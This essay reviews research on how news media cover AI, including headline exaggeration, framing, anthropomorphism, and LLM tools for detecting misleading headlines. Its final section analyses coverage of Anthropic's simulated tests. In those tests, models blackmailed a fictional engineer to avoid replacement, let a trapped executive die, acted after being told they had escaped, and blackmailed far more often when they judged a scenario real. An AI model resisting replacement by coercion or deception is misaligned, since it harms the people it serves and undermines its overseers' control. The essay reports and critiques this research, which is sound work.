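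Mismatches were rare in Korea, while 39 percent of the German headlines were stronger than their articles, but the two teams were looking for different things. Buhse and colleagues counted cases where the headline used "prevents" and the article used "might prevent". The Korean software was designed to find articles that are partly about something other than what readers would expect from the headline, such as one headlined "You Wouldn't Believe What Happens If You Do Yoga" that advertises a yoga course.

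Manufactured mismatches are easier to detect than most real ones because a foreign paragraph brings in different people, places and events. In the earlier example, the headline "AI model disables its monitor" appeared on an article about 12 of 200 simulated runs. Every paragraph is about the same model and monitor, and the headline is misleading only because it leaves out the number and the word "simulated". The training method may even teach the software to accept such headlines, because if an article already had an exaggerated headline and the program left it unchanged, it was used as an example of a good match.

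In *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) trained models to detect exaggeration by comparing the conclusions of press releases with those of the papers. The models did best when both texts described a correlation. They had the most trouble when one text made a direct causal claim ("causes") and the other a hedged one ("may cause").

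### How well language models do

A user can give a large language model a headline and its article and ask whether the headline is misleading, without needing manufactured examples. Rony and colleagues did this with their 60 articles in 2024, and GPT-4 mostly matched the three human annotators when they were unanimous. It flagged 15 of the 18 headlines that all three had found misleading, and one of the 23 that none had. It flagged only three of the nine that two annotators had found misleading, and two of the ten that only one had. The older GPT-3.5 flagged 21 of the 23 headlines that no annotator had found misleading, so its flags were no use for identifying misleading headlines.

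Newer language models come close to human judgment on clear cases. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), three postgraduate students judged 100 web articles for deceptive titles, bias, propaganda and misinformation. The models' labels correlated with the students' majority view at above 0.8 on all four tasks. The researchers considered deceptive titles relatively straightforward to judge, because the task mainly requires comparing a title with its text.

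Misleading headlines are harder to identify when everything in them is true but something important is left out. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 6,000 news previews, each a headline and a picture. Two AI models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, described what a reader would conclude from the preview alone and then from the full article, and labeled the preview misleading if the two conclusions differed substantially. The researchers kept only previews on which both models agreed, and human annotators confirmed more than 94 percent of the labels in the test set.

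Li and colleagues then tested open models, which anyone can download, on 1,000 of these previews, half of them misleading. One small model, LLaVA-7B, accepted every preview. Another, Qwen3-VL-8B, caught 42 percent of the misleading ones. The largest, Qwen3-VL-235B, caught 76 percent and wrongly flagged only 4 percent of the fair ones. A smaller model that reasons step by step caught slightly more, 79 percent, but wrongly flagged 40 percent of the fair previews. After they trained Qwen3-VL-8B for the task, it caught 88 percent, with a false alarm rate of 16 percent.

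In 67 percent of the misleading previews, the main fault was missing background or conditions. Such omissions matter most in coverage of AI safety tests. When the researchers had the headlines rewritten with at most three extra words, about 78 percent of the new versions no longer misled.

These results probably understate what the best current models can do, since Li and colleagues tested only open models, and more capable ones have appeared since. But the test was easier than real life because the researchers had discarded cases where the two labeling models disagreed. Misleading previews may also be much less common in a real news feed than in the test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 previews are misleading and a newsroom checks them all with a model as accurate as Qwen3-VL-235B. The model would catch 38 of the 50, but it would also flag 38 of the 950 fair ones, so half of its warnings would be wrong.

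Emotional headlines can also lead language models to overrate how serious an event is. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, wrote several headlines for each of 60 events, half of them invented, and had four Chinese models rate the severity of each event on a five-point scale. Headlines with emotional wording and an approximate number raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points over a plain headline, while positive wording lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52 points. Giving the models the article as well reduced the effect of the emotional headlines by 54 to 80 percent. A newsroom that uses software to check its headlines should therefore give it the article too, since it may otherwise flag accurate headlines for lurid wording and miss false ones that are worded calmly.

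### From health news to AI news

Findings reach the public in much the same way in both fields. The British results, especially those on animal research, suggest that if a company's announcement leaves out that a test was simulated, many articles will too.

Exaggerated causal claims, the best-studied kind of exaggeration in health news, are less of a problem in AI safety research because most safety tests are experiments. Researchers can run the same scenario with and without a threat of shutdown, and if the model's behavior changes, they can often conclude that the threat caused the change. Overstatements are usually about how often the behavior occurs and under what conditions.

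The German scale would miss much of this. "AI model disabled its monitor in 6% of simulated runs" and "AI is switching off its safety monitors" both lack a "may" or a "can", so a coder who went by those words would put both at the top level and record a match. A scale for AI news would have to record whether the text mentions the artificial setting, how often the behavior occurred, and how many models showed it.

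*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) offers a rare direct comparison between fields. The researchers paired about 800 findings from papers with sentences about the same findings in news stories and tweets, and had people with a degree in the relevant subject judge them. The news story or tweet made a stronger causal claim than the paper in 18.5 percent of computer science pairs and 14.1 percent of medical pairs. It expressed more certainty in 43.5 percent of computer science pairs, compared with 29.1 percent in medicine. Claims broader than the paper's were more common in medicine, at 50.2 percent of pairs compared with 42.9 percent in computer science.

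However, the judges often disagreed, with an average kappa of only about 0.2 for causal claims, certainty and generalization. They rated the certainty of the paper's sentence and the reported one separately, so if one judge would call a sentence "certain" and another "somewhat certain", the data can show a change where the wording hardly differs. There were also fewer than 170 computer science pairs, and the difference in causal claims is only about seven pairs. The higher certainty in reports on computer science is a larger difference and deserves a follow-up, but it would be rash to conclude that AI news is generally more exaggerated than health news.

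AI coverage may not be more sensational than health coverage. Wührl and colleagues found that about 40 percent of reports on both computer science and medicine were markedly more sensational than the paper they covered. Zhou and Zhang sorted 63,926 headlines from three Chinese news outlets by how manipulative their wording was. The most manipulative levels, which include suspense and threats, accounted for 25.2 percent of health headlines and 15.5 percent of technology headlines.

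The biggest difference between the fields is the baseline available to coders. Sumner and colleagues compared press releases and news with peer-reviewed papers, and warned that their figures for exaggeration were probably too low because many papers already exaggerate. Many AI safety findings have no peer-reviewed paper to compare against. If a system card overstates a result and the announcement, article and headline all repeat it faithfully, a study like Sumner's would find no exaggeration.

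AI papers use sensational language too. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted sensational words, such as those that stress novelty or importance, in the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, while the rate in papers outside machine learning rose much more slowly. Some of the papers may have deserved these words.

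In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers and had eight AI models score each one from 0 (fully supported by the rest of the paper) to 1 (clearly overstated). The models were slightly more critical on average when they also saw the peer reviewers' comments. Two human experts who rated 30 of the claims agreed fairly well with the scores. A similar check on system cards would show how much of the exaggeration in AI news is already in the cards before press officers or reporters write about them.

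## What studies of AI news coverage have found

Health researchers have traced individual findings from the paper to the headline, but researchers who study AI news have mostly asked broader questions about how hopeful or alarmed the coverage is, which risks it covers, and how often it describes software as if it were a person. They mainly study framing, which is the choice of what aspects of a subject to stress. A story about a hospital's new diagnostic program can stress the cancers it finds, the radiologists it may replace, or the company that sells it, and all three versions can be accurate. These studies therefore can't measure how often AI news exaggerates, but they describe the picture of AI that people get from it.

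Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that news coverage of AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 was largely positive and focused on the economy. In British news in 2018, nearly 60 percent of AI articles were about the industry's own products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from the industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

The number of articles then grew so fast that few researchers tried to read them in full. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) observe in *Disappointment or hype?* that most studies of coverage since ChatGPT use only headlines or parts of articles. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, for example, covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. Headlines are quick to collect, but studying them alone can't show what the articles contain.

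### Studies of headlines

Danger was the most common theme in British headlines about AI in early 2023. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 headlines about AI or chatbots published between January 1 and May 30. They grouped similar headlines into themes instead of using preset categories. They put 248 (37 percent) under "impending danger", including "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". Another 26 percent explained a product or an update, 13 percent described benefits, and 11 percent described misuse or mistakes, such as a wrong answer from Google's chatbot, after which the company's share price fell. The rest were mostly jokes, reporters' experiments with chatbots, and headlines that didn't fit any theme.

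The 37 percent figure measures the subject and tone of the headlines, not whether they were accurate. The theme covers everything from job losses to the end of humanity, and some of its headlines report warnings that someone actually gave. One, "AI threatens 'significant harm', admits chatbot boss", was about the head of OpenAI, who had urged US senators to regulate AI.

The timing may also have affected the result, because the monthly number of headlines rose from 38 in January to 195 in May, and more than half of the sample comes from April and May. Politics seems to have mattered less, as Roe and Perkins found few differences between left-leaning and right-leaning papers. The *Times* had a larger share of danger headlines (47 percent) than the *Daily Mail* (29 percent), although only about 30 headlines came from the *Mail*.

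Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, tried to measure "AI anxiety", which is more specific than a negative tone. They define it as the unease that coverage conveys when it presents AI as a sort of alien that is autonomous, opaque and independent of people. They took 1,682 headlines published in the six months before and the six months after the launch of ChatGPT. The headlines came from ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of the US, Britain, Spain, France and Germany.

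Sanguinetti and Palomo checked each headline, mostly with software, for features such as AI as the grammatical subject, a verb that normally describes people, the future tense, a question, or a scenario in which AI escapes human control. They kept nine features and applied principal component analysis, which merges features that tend to vary together into a few scores. They added three of these scores and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 10. Names of specific people, places or organizations lowered a headline's total, because they tie a story to something concrete.

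After the launch, the index rose by 10.6 percent overall. It rose by 61.4 percent in the regional papers and fell by 6.8 percent in the national ones. Negative headlines became more common, but positive ones outnumbered them throughout the year. Roe and Perkins, who studied some of the same months, found almost three danger headlines for every positive one. The two studies covered different papers and judged tone differently, one with sentiment software and the other by reading.

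The large increase in the regional papers probably comes partly from a change in the mix of papers. Sanguinetti and Palomo discuss the changes at four of the five, where the index rose by 16 to 59 percent, less than the 61 percent for the whole group. *La Voz de Galicia*, the calmest of all ten papers, published 79 AI headlines before the launch, about three quarters of the regional total based on the study's growth figures. Its share then fell to about a third because other regional papers had suddenly started to cover AI.

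The index also counts common features of ordinary headlines as signs of anxiety. "AI will help you plan your summer" has AI as its subject, a future-tense verb, a pronoun and easy words, which all raise its score, but few readers would find it alarming. The nine features also don't measure the same thing very consistently. Their reliability coefficient was 0.587. It would be 1 if they all measured the same thing perfectly, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

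In the largest of the headline studies, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analyzed nearly 70,000 headlines and reached the most negative conclusion. They found persistent negative and fearful language, which they believe makes people resist AI. An earlier preprint, *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), gives more detail. The headlines came from Google News and dated from November 2020 to February 2024, and 67,091 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and cleaned the data. Experts read a random 12,000 of them and judged that 1,284, or 10.7 percent, evoked fear, worry, anxiety or concern. A program that sorted all the headlines into positive and negative, with no neutral category, classified 60 percent as positive.

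The preprint calls this an "unreasonable level" of negativity and fear, but about one headline in nine seems modest for a technology with serious risks. The experts also applied the fearful label broadly, including to a headline about OpenAI's aim to build AI as smart as humans. The researchers argue that a small amount of frightening news can do a lot of harm, like a pinch of cyanide in a large bowl of rice. That may be true, but counting headlines can't show how they affect readers.

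Some of these headlines came from outside newsrooms. The biggest source was *AI Times*, a South Korean trade publication, followed by *Forbes* and PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. The collection also included company blogs from Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies rarely try to frighten people about their own products, so the share of fearful headlines in newspapers alone could well be higher than 10.7 percent.

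### Studies of whole articles

Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 complete articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. All of them appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 variables, including whether it stressed AI's benefits or its drawbacks, such as risks, problems and failures. The students agreed well on most variables. Benefits were more prominent in 46 percent of the articles and drawbacks in 37 percent. Neither was more prominent in the remaining 17 percent.

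That slight lead for benefits depends on the mix of newspapers. The *Wall Street Journal* supplied 100 of the 208 articles and was by far the most positive. Benefits were ahead in 58 percent of its articles and costs in 27 percent. At the *Washington Post*, costs were ahead in 50 percent and benefits in 29 percent. If each newspaper had equal weight, the averages would be about 42 percent for benefits and 40 percent for costs.

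The problems the articles described were mostly mundane. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, such as programs that worked less well than their makers had promised, and about a quarter mentioned bias and inequality. Only five mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Ninety percent focused on the present. Grand promises were also rare, and disappointment was more common. One *New York Times* article treated IBM's Watson, which the company had once promoted with grand visions, as a lesson in the pitfalls of hype.

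An article's tone varied greatly with its sources. Of the 52 articles that cited only people with a stake in the product under discussion, 71 percent stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent of the 41 articles that cited nobody with such a stake. Some of this difference may be due to the topic, since a reporter covering a product launch will call the developer, while one investigating a wrongful arrest will call other people. Still, the difference suggests that a story about a company's safety tests could look quite different if the reporter spoke only to the company.

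A second study, by João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen, analyzed how the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil wrote about AI between June 2020 and September 2023. This period includes the first ten months after ChatGPT's release. *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of the study, describes recurring themes but gives no percentages. Magalhães and Smit found less hype than critics often claim. The papers tended to present AI's arrival as unavoidable and its consequences as uncertain, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over what would happen.

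These articles were not especially calm. Articles in all three papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. Magalhães doesn't think the lack of hype excuses the journalists. He thinks they served the interests of large technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the broadest of the full-text studies, examined which AI risks get covered. It used 31,252 English-language articles about AI from outlets in six countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. The language model GPT-4o read each article and summarized any harm the article attributed to AI. It found at least one harm in 12,385 articles, or 40 percent. The model then sorted the harms into the seven categories of the MIT AI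 Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks. Its choices closely matched the researchers' own on a test sample of 300.

The table gives the percentage of articles that mentioned each type of harm, among those that mentioned any. An article could count in several columns.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Misuse by malicious actors | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
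|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

Alignment failures belong to another category, which covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. Its share was highest in Israel, at 21.4 percent, and in the US, at 20.0 percent. Because only 40 percent of all articles mentioned any harm, fewer than 9 percent of all articles can have dealt with this category. Many of those were about something other than alignment, since the category also includes systems that don't work well. In this sample, stories about AI that acts against its developers' intentions were therefore a small part of AI news up to October 2024.

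American outlets wrote about AI safety differently depending on their politics. Left-leaning outlets tended to describe systems that lacked ability or robustness, such as ChatGPT, whose safeguards people could easily get around. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and the loss of human control. Depending on which outlets they read, people could therefore see "AI safety" mainly as a matter of unreliable products or of survival.

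Allaham and colleagues could download only about a sixth of the articles they had selected. Others had disappeared or were behind paywalls, so the sample probably underrepresents subscription newspapers such as the three that Vicsek and colleagues studied.

### Are the headlines more alarming than the articles?

The overall figures don't show that headlines are more alarming than articles, though a reader might get that impression from comparing British headlines about "impending danger" with American articles about clumsy software.

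| Study | Text | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and Perkins | Headlines | January–May 2023 | Impending danger | 37% |
| *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* | Headlines | November 2020–February 2024 | Fear, worry, anxiety or concern | 11% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Whole articles | July 2021–June 2022 | More stress on costs than on benefits | 37% |
| Allaham and colleagues | Whole articles | January 2022–October 2024 | At least one harm from AI | 40% |

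The lowest figure comes from headlines and the highest from articles. Each study counted something different, so this isn't good evidence against a gap between headlines and articles either. For example, Allaham and colleagues would count an article that mentions a chatbot's wrong answers in its tenth paragraph, though it might not alarm anyone.

The studies seem to differ in the kind of trouble they found. The British headlines were often about future disaster, while the American articles mostly described present shortcomings, but the American articles also came from an earlier and quieter period. Magalhães and Smit, whose study included the months after ChatGPT's launch, found comparisons with nuclear weapons in newspaper coverage too. The American articles may be calmer partly because of their date and partly because they came from three newspapers that are less sensational than the *Daily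 Star*.

Headlines can also differ from articles because they are shorter. Nearly half of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded stressed one side but also mentioned the other. Headlines have little room to do this, since those in *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* averaged fewer than 11 words. If an article spends twelve paragraphs on the dangers of a new model and eight on its benefits, the headline will probably mention only a danger. Coders would then record a one-sided headline and a mixed article, even if the headline fairly summarized the main point.

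No published study seems to have scored the headlines and text of the same AI articles separately on the same scale, which would be necessary to measure the gap between them. *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* states that articles often temper or contradict the sensational claims in their headlines, but it takes this from earlier research and does not measure it.

The closest existing study, Tohidi and Haider's *Don't Judge a News Story by its Headline*, concerns political slant. It used 34,000 articles that ten major publishers had placed prominently on their websites in the first three months of 2024. GPT-4 scored each headline, and separately the article without its headline, from −5 (strongly pro-Democrat) to +5 (strongly pro-Republican). At almost every publisher, the headlines were less slanted than the articles. One Fox News headline said only that President Biden's State of the Union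 speech had shown that his presidency was "based on one word". The article itself attacked Biden at length, including over his age.

Many people would expect the opposite, and Tohidi and Haider suggest that publishers write neutral headlines to appeal to readers across the political spectrum. But a model may score headlines near zero simply because ten words contain fewer signs of slant than a thousand. A study of alarm in AI news could have the same problem. We therefore can't assume that AI headlines are more alarming than their articles overall, even though many individual headlines clearly are.

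### Software described as a person

Anthropomorphism means describing a machine in words that imply human thoughts, feelings or intentions. Searching for words such as "thinks" or "wants" finds some cases but misses others, such as "the system fooled its operators". AnthroScore, a measure of anthropomorphism by Cheng and colleagues, is based on pronouns instead, so it doesn't need a word list.

Their software searches for a short list of words such as "algorithm", "model", "system" and "software", and replaces each with a blank. RoBERTa, a language model whose training consisted of filling in missing words, then estimates the probability of each pronoun in that place. The score A compares the total for "he", "she", "him" and "her" with the total for "it" and "its":

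A = ln(P<sub>human</sub> / P<sub>non-human</sub>)

One of the paper's sample sentences is "The machine learning model will start to become aware of the visual world." People become aware of things, so a human pronoun fits the blank easily. The table compares this sentence with one invented to resemble a sentence from a typical research abstract, and the probabilities are also invented.

| Sentence with the system removed | Human pronouns | Non-human pronouns | Ratio | Score |
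|---|---|---|---|---|
| ____ will start to become aware of the visual world. | 0.24 | 0.06 | 4 | 1.39 |
| We trained ____ on 10,000 photographs. | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −3.00 |

In the first sentence, a human pronoun is four times as likely as a non-human one. If the non-human pronoun were four times as likely instead, the ratio would be 0.25 and the score −1.39, which is equally far from zero in the other direction. The score for a longer text is the average of its sentence scores, which is about −0.80 for these two.

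Most real sentences are closer to the second example. In a random sample of 300, the average score was −3.28, meaning a non-human pronoun was about 27 times as likely as a human one. Two of the researchers also judged these sentences without seeing the scores, and the ones they considered anthropomorphic were more likely to have above-average scores. The two researchers' agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.40 at first but rose to 0.87 after they discussed their disagreements and judged the sentences again.

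News headlines still scored higher than research abstracts when Cheng and colleagues used only the abstracts of papers that the news articles cited. They ran this comparison because reporters might prefer papers whose authors already write about software in human terms, which could explain the gap. The result also held when they removed sentences with reporting verbs, a check that mattered because "say" was one of the most typical verbs in high-scoring news sentences.

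However, the difference may come partly from the articles' opening lines, which the researchers scored together with the headlines. A higher average also doesn't mean that the typical headline presents software as a person, because a group of texts can score higher than the abstracts and still be below zero. And the list of search words doesn't include "AI" on its own, so the search would miss a headline such as "AI plotted to hide its mistakes", which is the kind of sentence critics have in mind.

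A sentence can score high without treating the machine as a person. One high-scoring example from the news begins "Large language models don't actually think", which a reader would take as a warning against anthropomorphism. But sentences about thinking or not thinking are usually about people, so "he" or "she" fits the blank well.

For *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) started with 18,032 articles published from 2022 to 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. Software picked out 1,631 articles that were mainly about large language models, then found 2,188 sentences in which such a model was the grammatical subject. Human coders judged whether each sentence presented the model as an agent, something that acts by itself, and whether it also attributed a human-like mind to the model.

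Of the articles about language models, 45.5 percent presented the technology as an agent, as a sentence like "ChatGPT wrote the essay" does. Only 8.8 percent also gave it a mind, as in "ChatGPT believes the essay is good," and none ascribed feelings or experiences to it. The rate of such language varied by outlet and was above average at the *New York Times*, the *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP, but it did not differ clearly between regions.

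Nguyen and Wischnewski also examined why journalists used this language. Some repeated a company's way of talking about its product, some used a convenient shorthand, and some attacked the technology, for example by calling chatbots "bullshitters". Only about 6 percent of the sentences denied that the model was an agent.

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. AnthroScore also picks up harmless phrases such as "the system must decide", while the 8.8 percent figure includes only explicit references to a mind. One study looked at headlines and opening lines, and the other at whole articles. Both results could be right if headline writers use human-like verbs more than reporters do, but nobody seems to have compared the headlines and texts of the same articles.

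Researchers also use a lot of this language. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* counted the abstracts that contained at least one sentence with an AnthroScore above zero. Among computer science papers that mentioned a system, network or model, the share rose from 34 percent in January 2023 to 40 percent in December 2024. Among papers on language models, it rose from just over 40 percent to the 48 percent mentioned earlier. These percentages can't be compared with the 8.8 percent for news articles, because an abstract counts if it has even one sentence like "the system must decide".

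Cheng and colleagues found that anthropomorphic language increased steadily in research abstracts between 2007 and 2023, with no significant increase in news headlines. That makes it hard to blame journalists alone for the way people talk about AI. Much of the vocabulary comes from researchers, who call a false answer a "hallucination" and the covert pursuit of misaligned goals "scheming", so a reporter who writes that a model schemed may be quoting the paper correctly.

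Replacing every such word could also make a story less clear. "The model deceived its user" is short, while a strictly mechanical description of the same event might take a paragraph. A verb becomes a problem when it implies a motive that the researchers didn't test for, which was part of the 2026 dispute over the word "rogue". The hypothetical headline "AI plotted to hide its mistakes" implies such a motive. "AI left failed tests out of its summary" still presents the software as an agent, but it doesn't imply a motive for the omission.

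## Safety tests reported as if they had happened in the world

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a conference in London that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a simulation. He said the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and the operator kept calling off its attacks. Headlines about a rogue drone soon spread, some without mentioning a simulation. Even the headlines that called the killing simulated described a test that never took place. The Air Force later denied running one, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had only meant to describe a thought experiment.

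Most later stories of this kind have been based on real experiments. The best known began on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and its system card.

### The blackmail test

In one group of tests, Anthropic asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to invented emails. Some implied that the company would soon take Claude offline and replace it with a new AI system, and others that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The instructions also told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Claude's values, and more often when they implied that the values differed.

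In the scenario that produced this result, according to the card, "the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement". Claude otherwise strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic described blackmail and similar extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and did not think they reflected a tendency "present in ordinary contexts".

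The model resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs of one scenario, which the researchers had built to produce that behavior. They called blackmail "rare" across the whole range of situations they tried. Reporters working from the same document could give readers opposite impressions, depending on which of the two they quoted.

### What the headlines left out

News outlets reported the result within days. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* makes the behavior sound like a general rule, and Fox Business's *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* (Wolf, 2025) uses almost the same words. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* read like reports of an incident. *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened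 to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025), in *Fortune*, also uses the past tense, as if the engineer and the affair were real.

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) has the most defensible wording of the group, because a contrived test can establish that a model has an ability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* included the 84 percent figure in its headline.

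None of these seven headlines contains the word "test", "simulated" or "fictional". PC Gamer came closest by mentioning "rollouts", which are test runs, but few readers would know the term. The table shows where five of the articles explained the setup.

| Outlet | Headline wording | Explanation in the article |
|---|---|---|
| eWeek | "Threatens Blackmail" | First paragraph: "simulated" behavior in a "fictional scenario" |
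| *Fortune*, Nolan | "threatened to reveal engineer's affair" | Summary above the text: "a fictional test"; second paragraph: "a pretend company" |
| BBC | "resorts to blackmail" | First paragraph: "testing"; ninth paragraph: "a fictional company" |
| Axios | "shows ability to deceive and blackmail" | After the company's risk rating for the model: "fictional emails" |
| The Decoder | "blackmailed an engineer" | In the passage on blackmail and escape: "simulated threats" and "test runs" |

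The *Fortune* and eWeek articles said near the start that the scenario was invented. The BBC article didn't say the company was fictional until its ninth paragraph, and it never said the emails were. But it did quote the phrase "rare and difficult to elicit" in its fourth paragraph, and it later explained that the model could choose only between blackmail and replacement.

Some errors in the text of the articles made the findings sound less serious. The BBC's headline overstated the system card, but its article ended by saying Anthropic had concluded that the worrying behaviors did not represent "fresh risks". Anthropic had written that they weren't a "major new risk", and had added that the model's greater abilities implied "some potential increase in risk".

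The Decoder described a scenario in which Claude believed it had escaped from Anthropic's servers. According to the article, Claude then took steps to ensure its survival and documented its "ethical decisions" without being prompted. In the system card's example of this scenario, the prompt tells the model that it has already escaped and should continue establishing itself. Anthropic saw the behavior as a form of excessive obedience. The log of ethical decisions appears in the transcript of a different test, in which Claude found evidence that its makers would retrain it for the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

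The more serious problem is in the second half of PC Gamer's headline, which said that Claude engages in strategic deception more than any other leading model. The finding came from Apollo Research, an outside laboratory that had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic attributed Apollo's results mainly to that version's tendency to obey harmful instructions, which the company had largely corrected before the release. Anthropic believed the final model would behave about as well as others on the market in such tests, but had not repeated Apollo's tests on it.

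The story also reached the OECD's public database of AI incidents, as *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025). The entry's AI-generated summary classifies the case as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had yet come to harm. That is correct, and clearer than most of the headlines. But the entry also lists workers as affected and names psychological and reputational harm, although the only worker under threat was fictional.

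### 84 percent and 96 percent

In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. The model plays "Alex", an AI that monitors a company's email. It learns that an executive named Kyle Johnson will shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. In the best-known version, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs.

The two tests had different conditions, so this does not correct the 84 percent in the system card. The table lists several results for Claude Opus 4.

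| Test | Conditions | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| System card, May 2025 | Replacement is more capable and shares the model's values | 84% |
| June study | Model must serve American interests; replacement has opposite goals | 96% |
| June study | Model has no assigned goal; replacement has the same goals | 86% |
| June study | As in the 96% test, plus an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
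| June study | No threat to the model and no conflict over goals | 0% |

The test conditions mattered even more for some other models. When the models had an assigned goal and were threatened with replacement, 12 of the 16 attempted blackmail in more than half of the runs. With the threat alone, only six did, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 80 percent to about zero.

Anthropic had also shaped the scenario to get this behavior, repeatedly revising the prompts to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave. The researchers closed off other solutions by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that anyone who might replace Kyle held the same views. This left only one kind of misbehavior to count, which made the models easier to compare.

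A further experiment shows how sensitive the result was. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. It called the situation a test in 64.8 percent of 500 runs and real in 21.4 percent, and left the question open in the rest. It attempted blackmail in 6.5 percent of the runs it called a test and 55.1 percent of those it called real. Even if it had attempted blackmail in every run where it left the question open, the overall rate would have been only about 30 percent.

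Anthropic concluded that if a model misbehaves more when it takes a situation for real, artificial tests may underestimate how much it would misbehave outside them. A skeptic might instead conclude that the scenario loses much of its effect once something prompts the model to doubt it. Anthropic also warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behavior, so neither interpretation is certain.

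*Fortune* also covered the June study. In *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, Nolan (2025) described the May test from the system card, reported that the leading models had all behaved similarly in "the same test", and then gave the June figures. A reader would naturally take 96 percent for the result of the May test. Nolan also gave DeepSeek-R1's 79 percent as the lowest rate, although four models in Anthropic's full chart had rates of 15 percent or less. The mistake probably came from a shorter chart near the top of Anthropic's page, which showed only five popular models, with DeepSeek-R1 at the bottom.

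In the study's most extreme scenario, Kyle is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can let him die by cancelling the automatic call for help. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived" and used it to find out whether there were acts the models would never commit. Nolan reported this caveat and said that the majority of models were willing to cause the death. Seven of the ten models in the results cancelled the call in more than half of the runs. The researchers had left out any model that cancelled it in more than 1 percent of runs when the scenario gave it no reason to let Kyle die, since such a model had probably misunderstood the situation.

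### "Turning evil from reading too much sci-fi"

The blackmail story returned to the news in May 2026, when Anthropic published its work on the causes of the behavior. Siddell's (2026) GB News article, *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, blamed "reading too much sci-fi" in the rest of its headline. The article's first sentence makes the same claim, so the headline matches the article. The third paragraph mentions that the company was fictional, but a reader could still believe the human user was real.

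Other outlets attributed the explanation to the company. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) mentions a "theoretical testing scenario" in its first sentence. The Next Web (2026) used the headline "Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI". Palat used the most cautious wording, claiming only a link in Gulf News's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

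*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these stories, gives a different main cause. It found that gaps in Claude's safety training were "largely responsible", because in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on patterns from the text it had first learned from. At the time, almost all of that safety training consisted of ordinary chats, none of which taught Claude how to behave when it could send emails or use other tools on its own. The report also considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded such behavior in safety training, and whether the behavior was a side effect of training in other skills.

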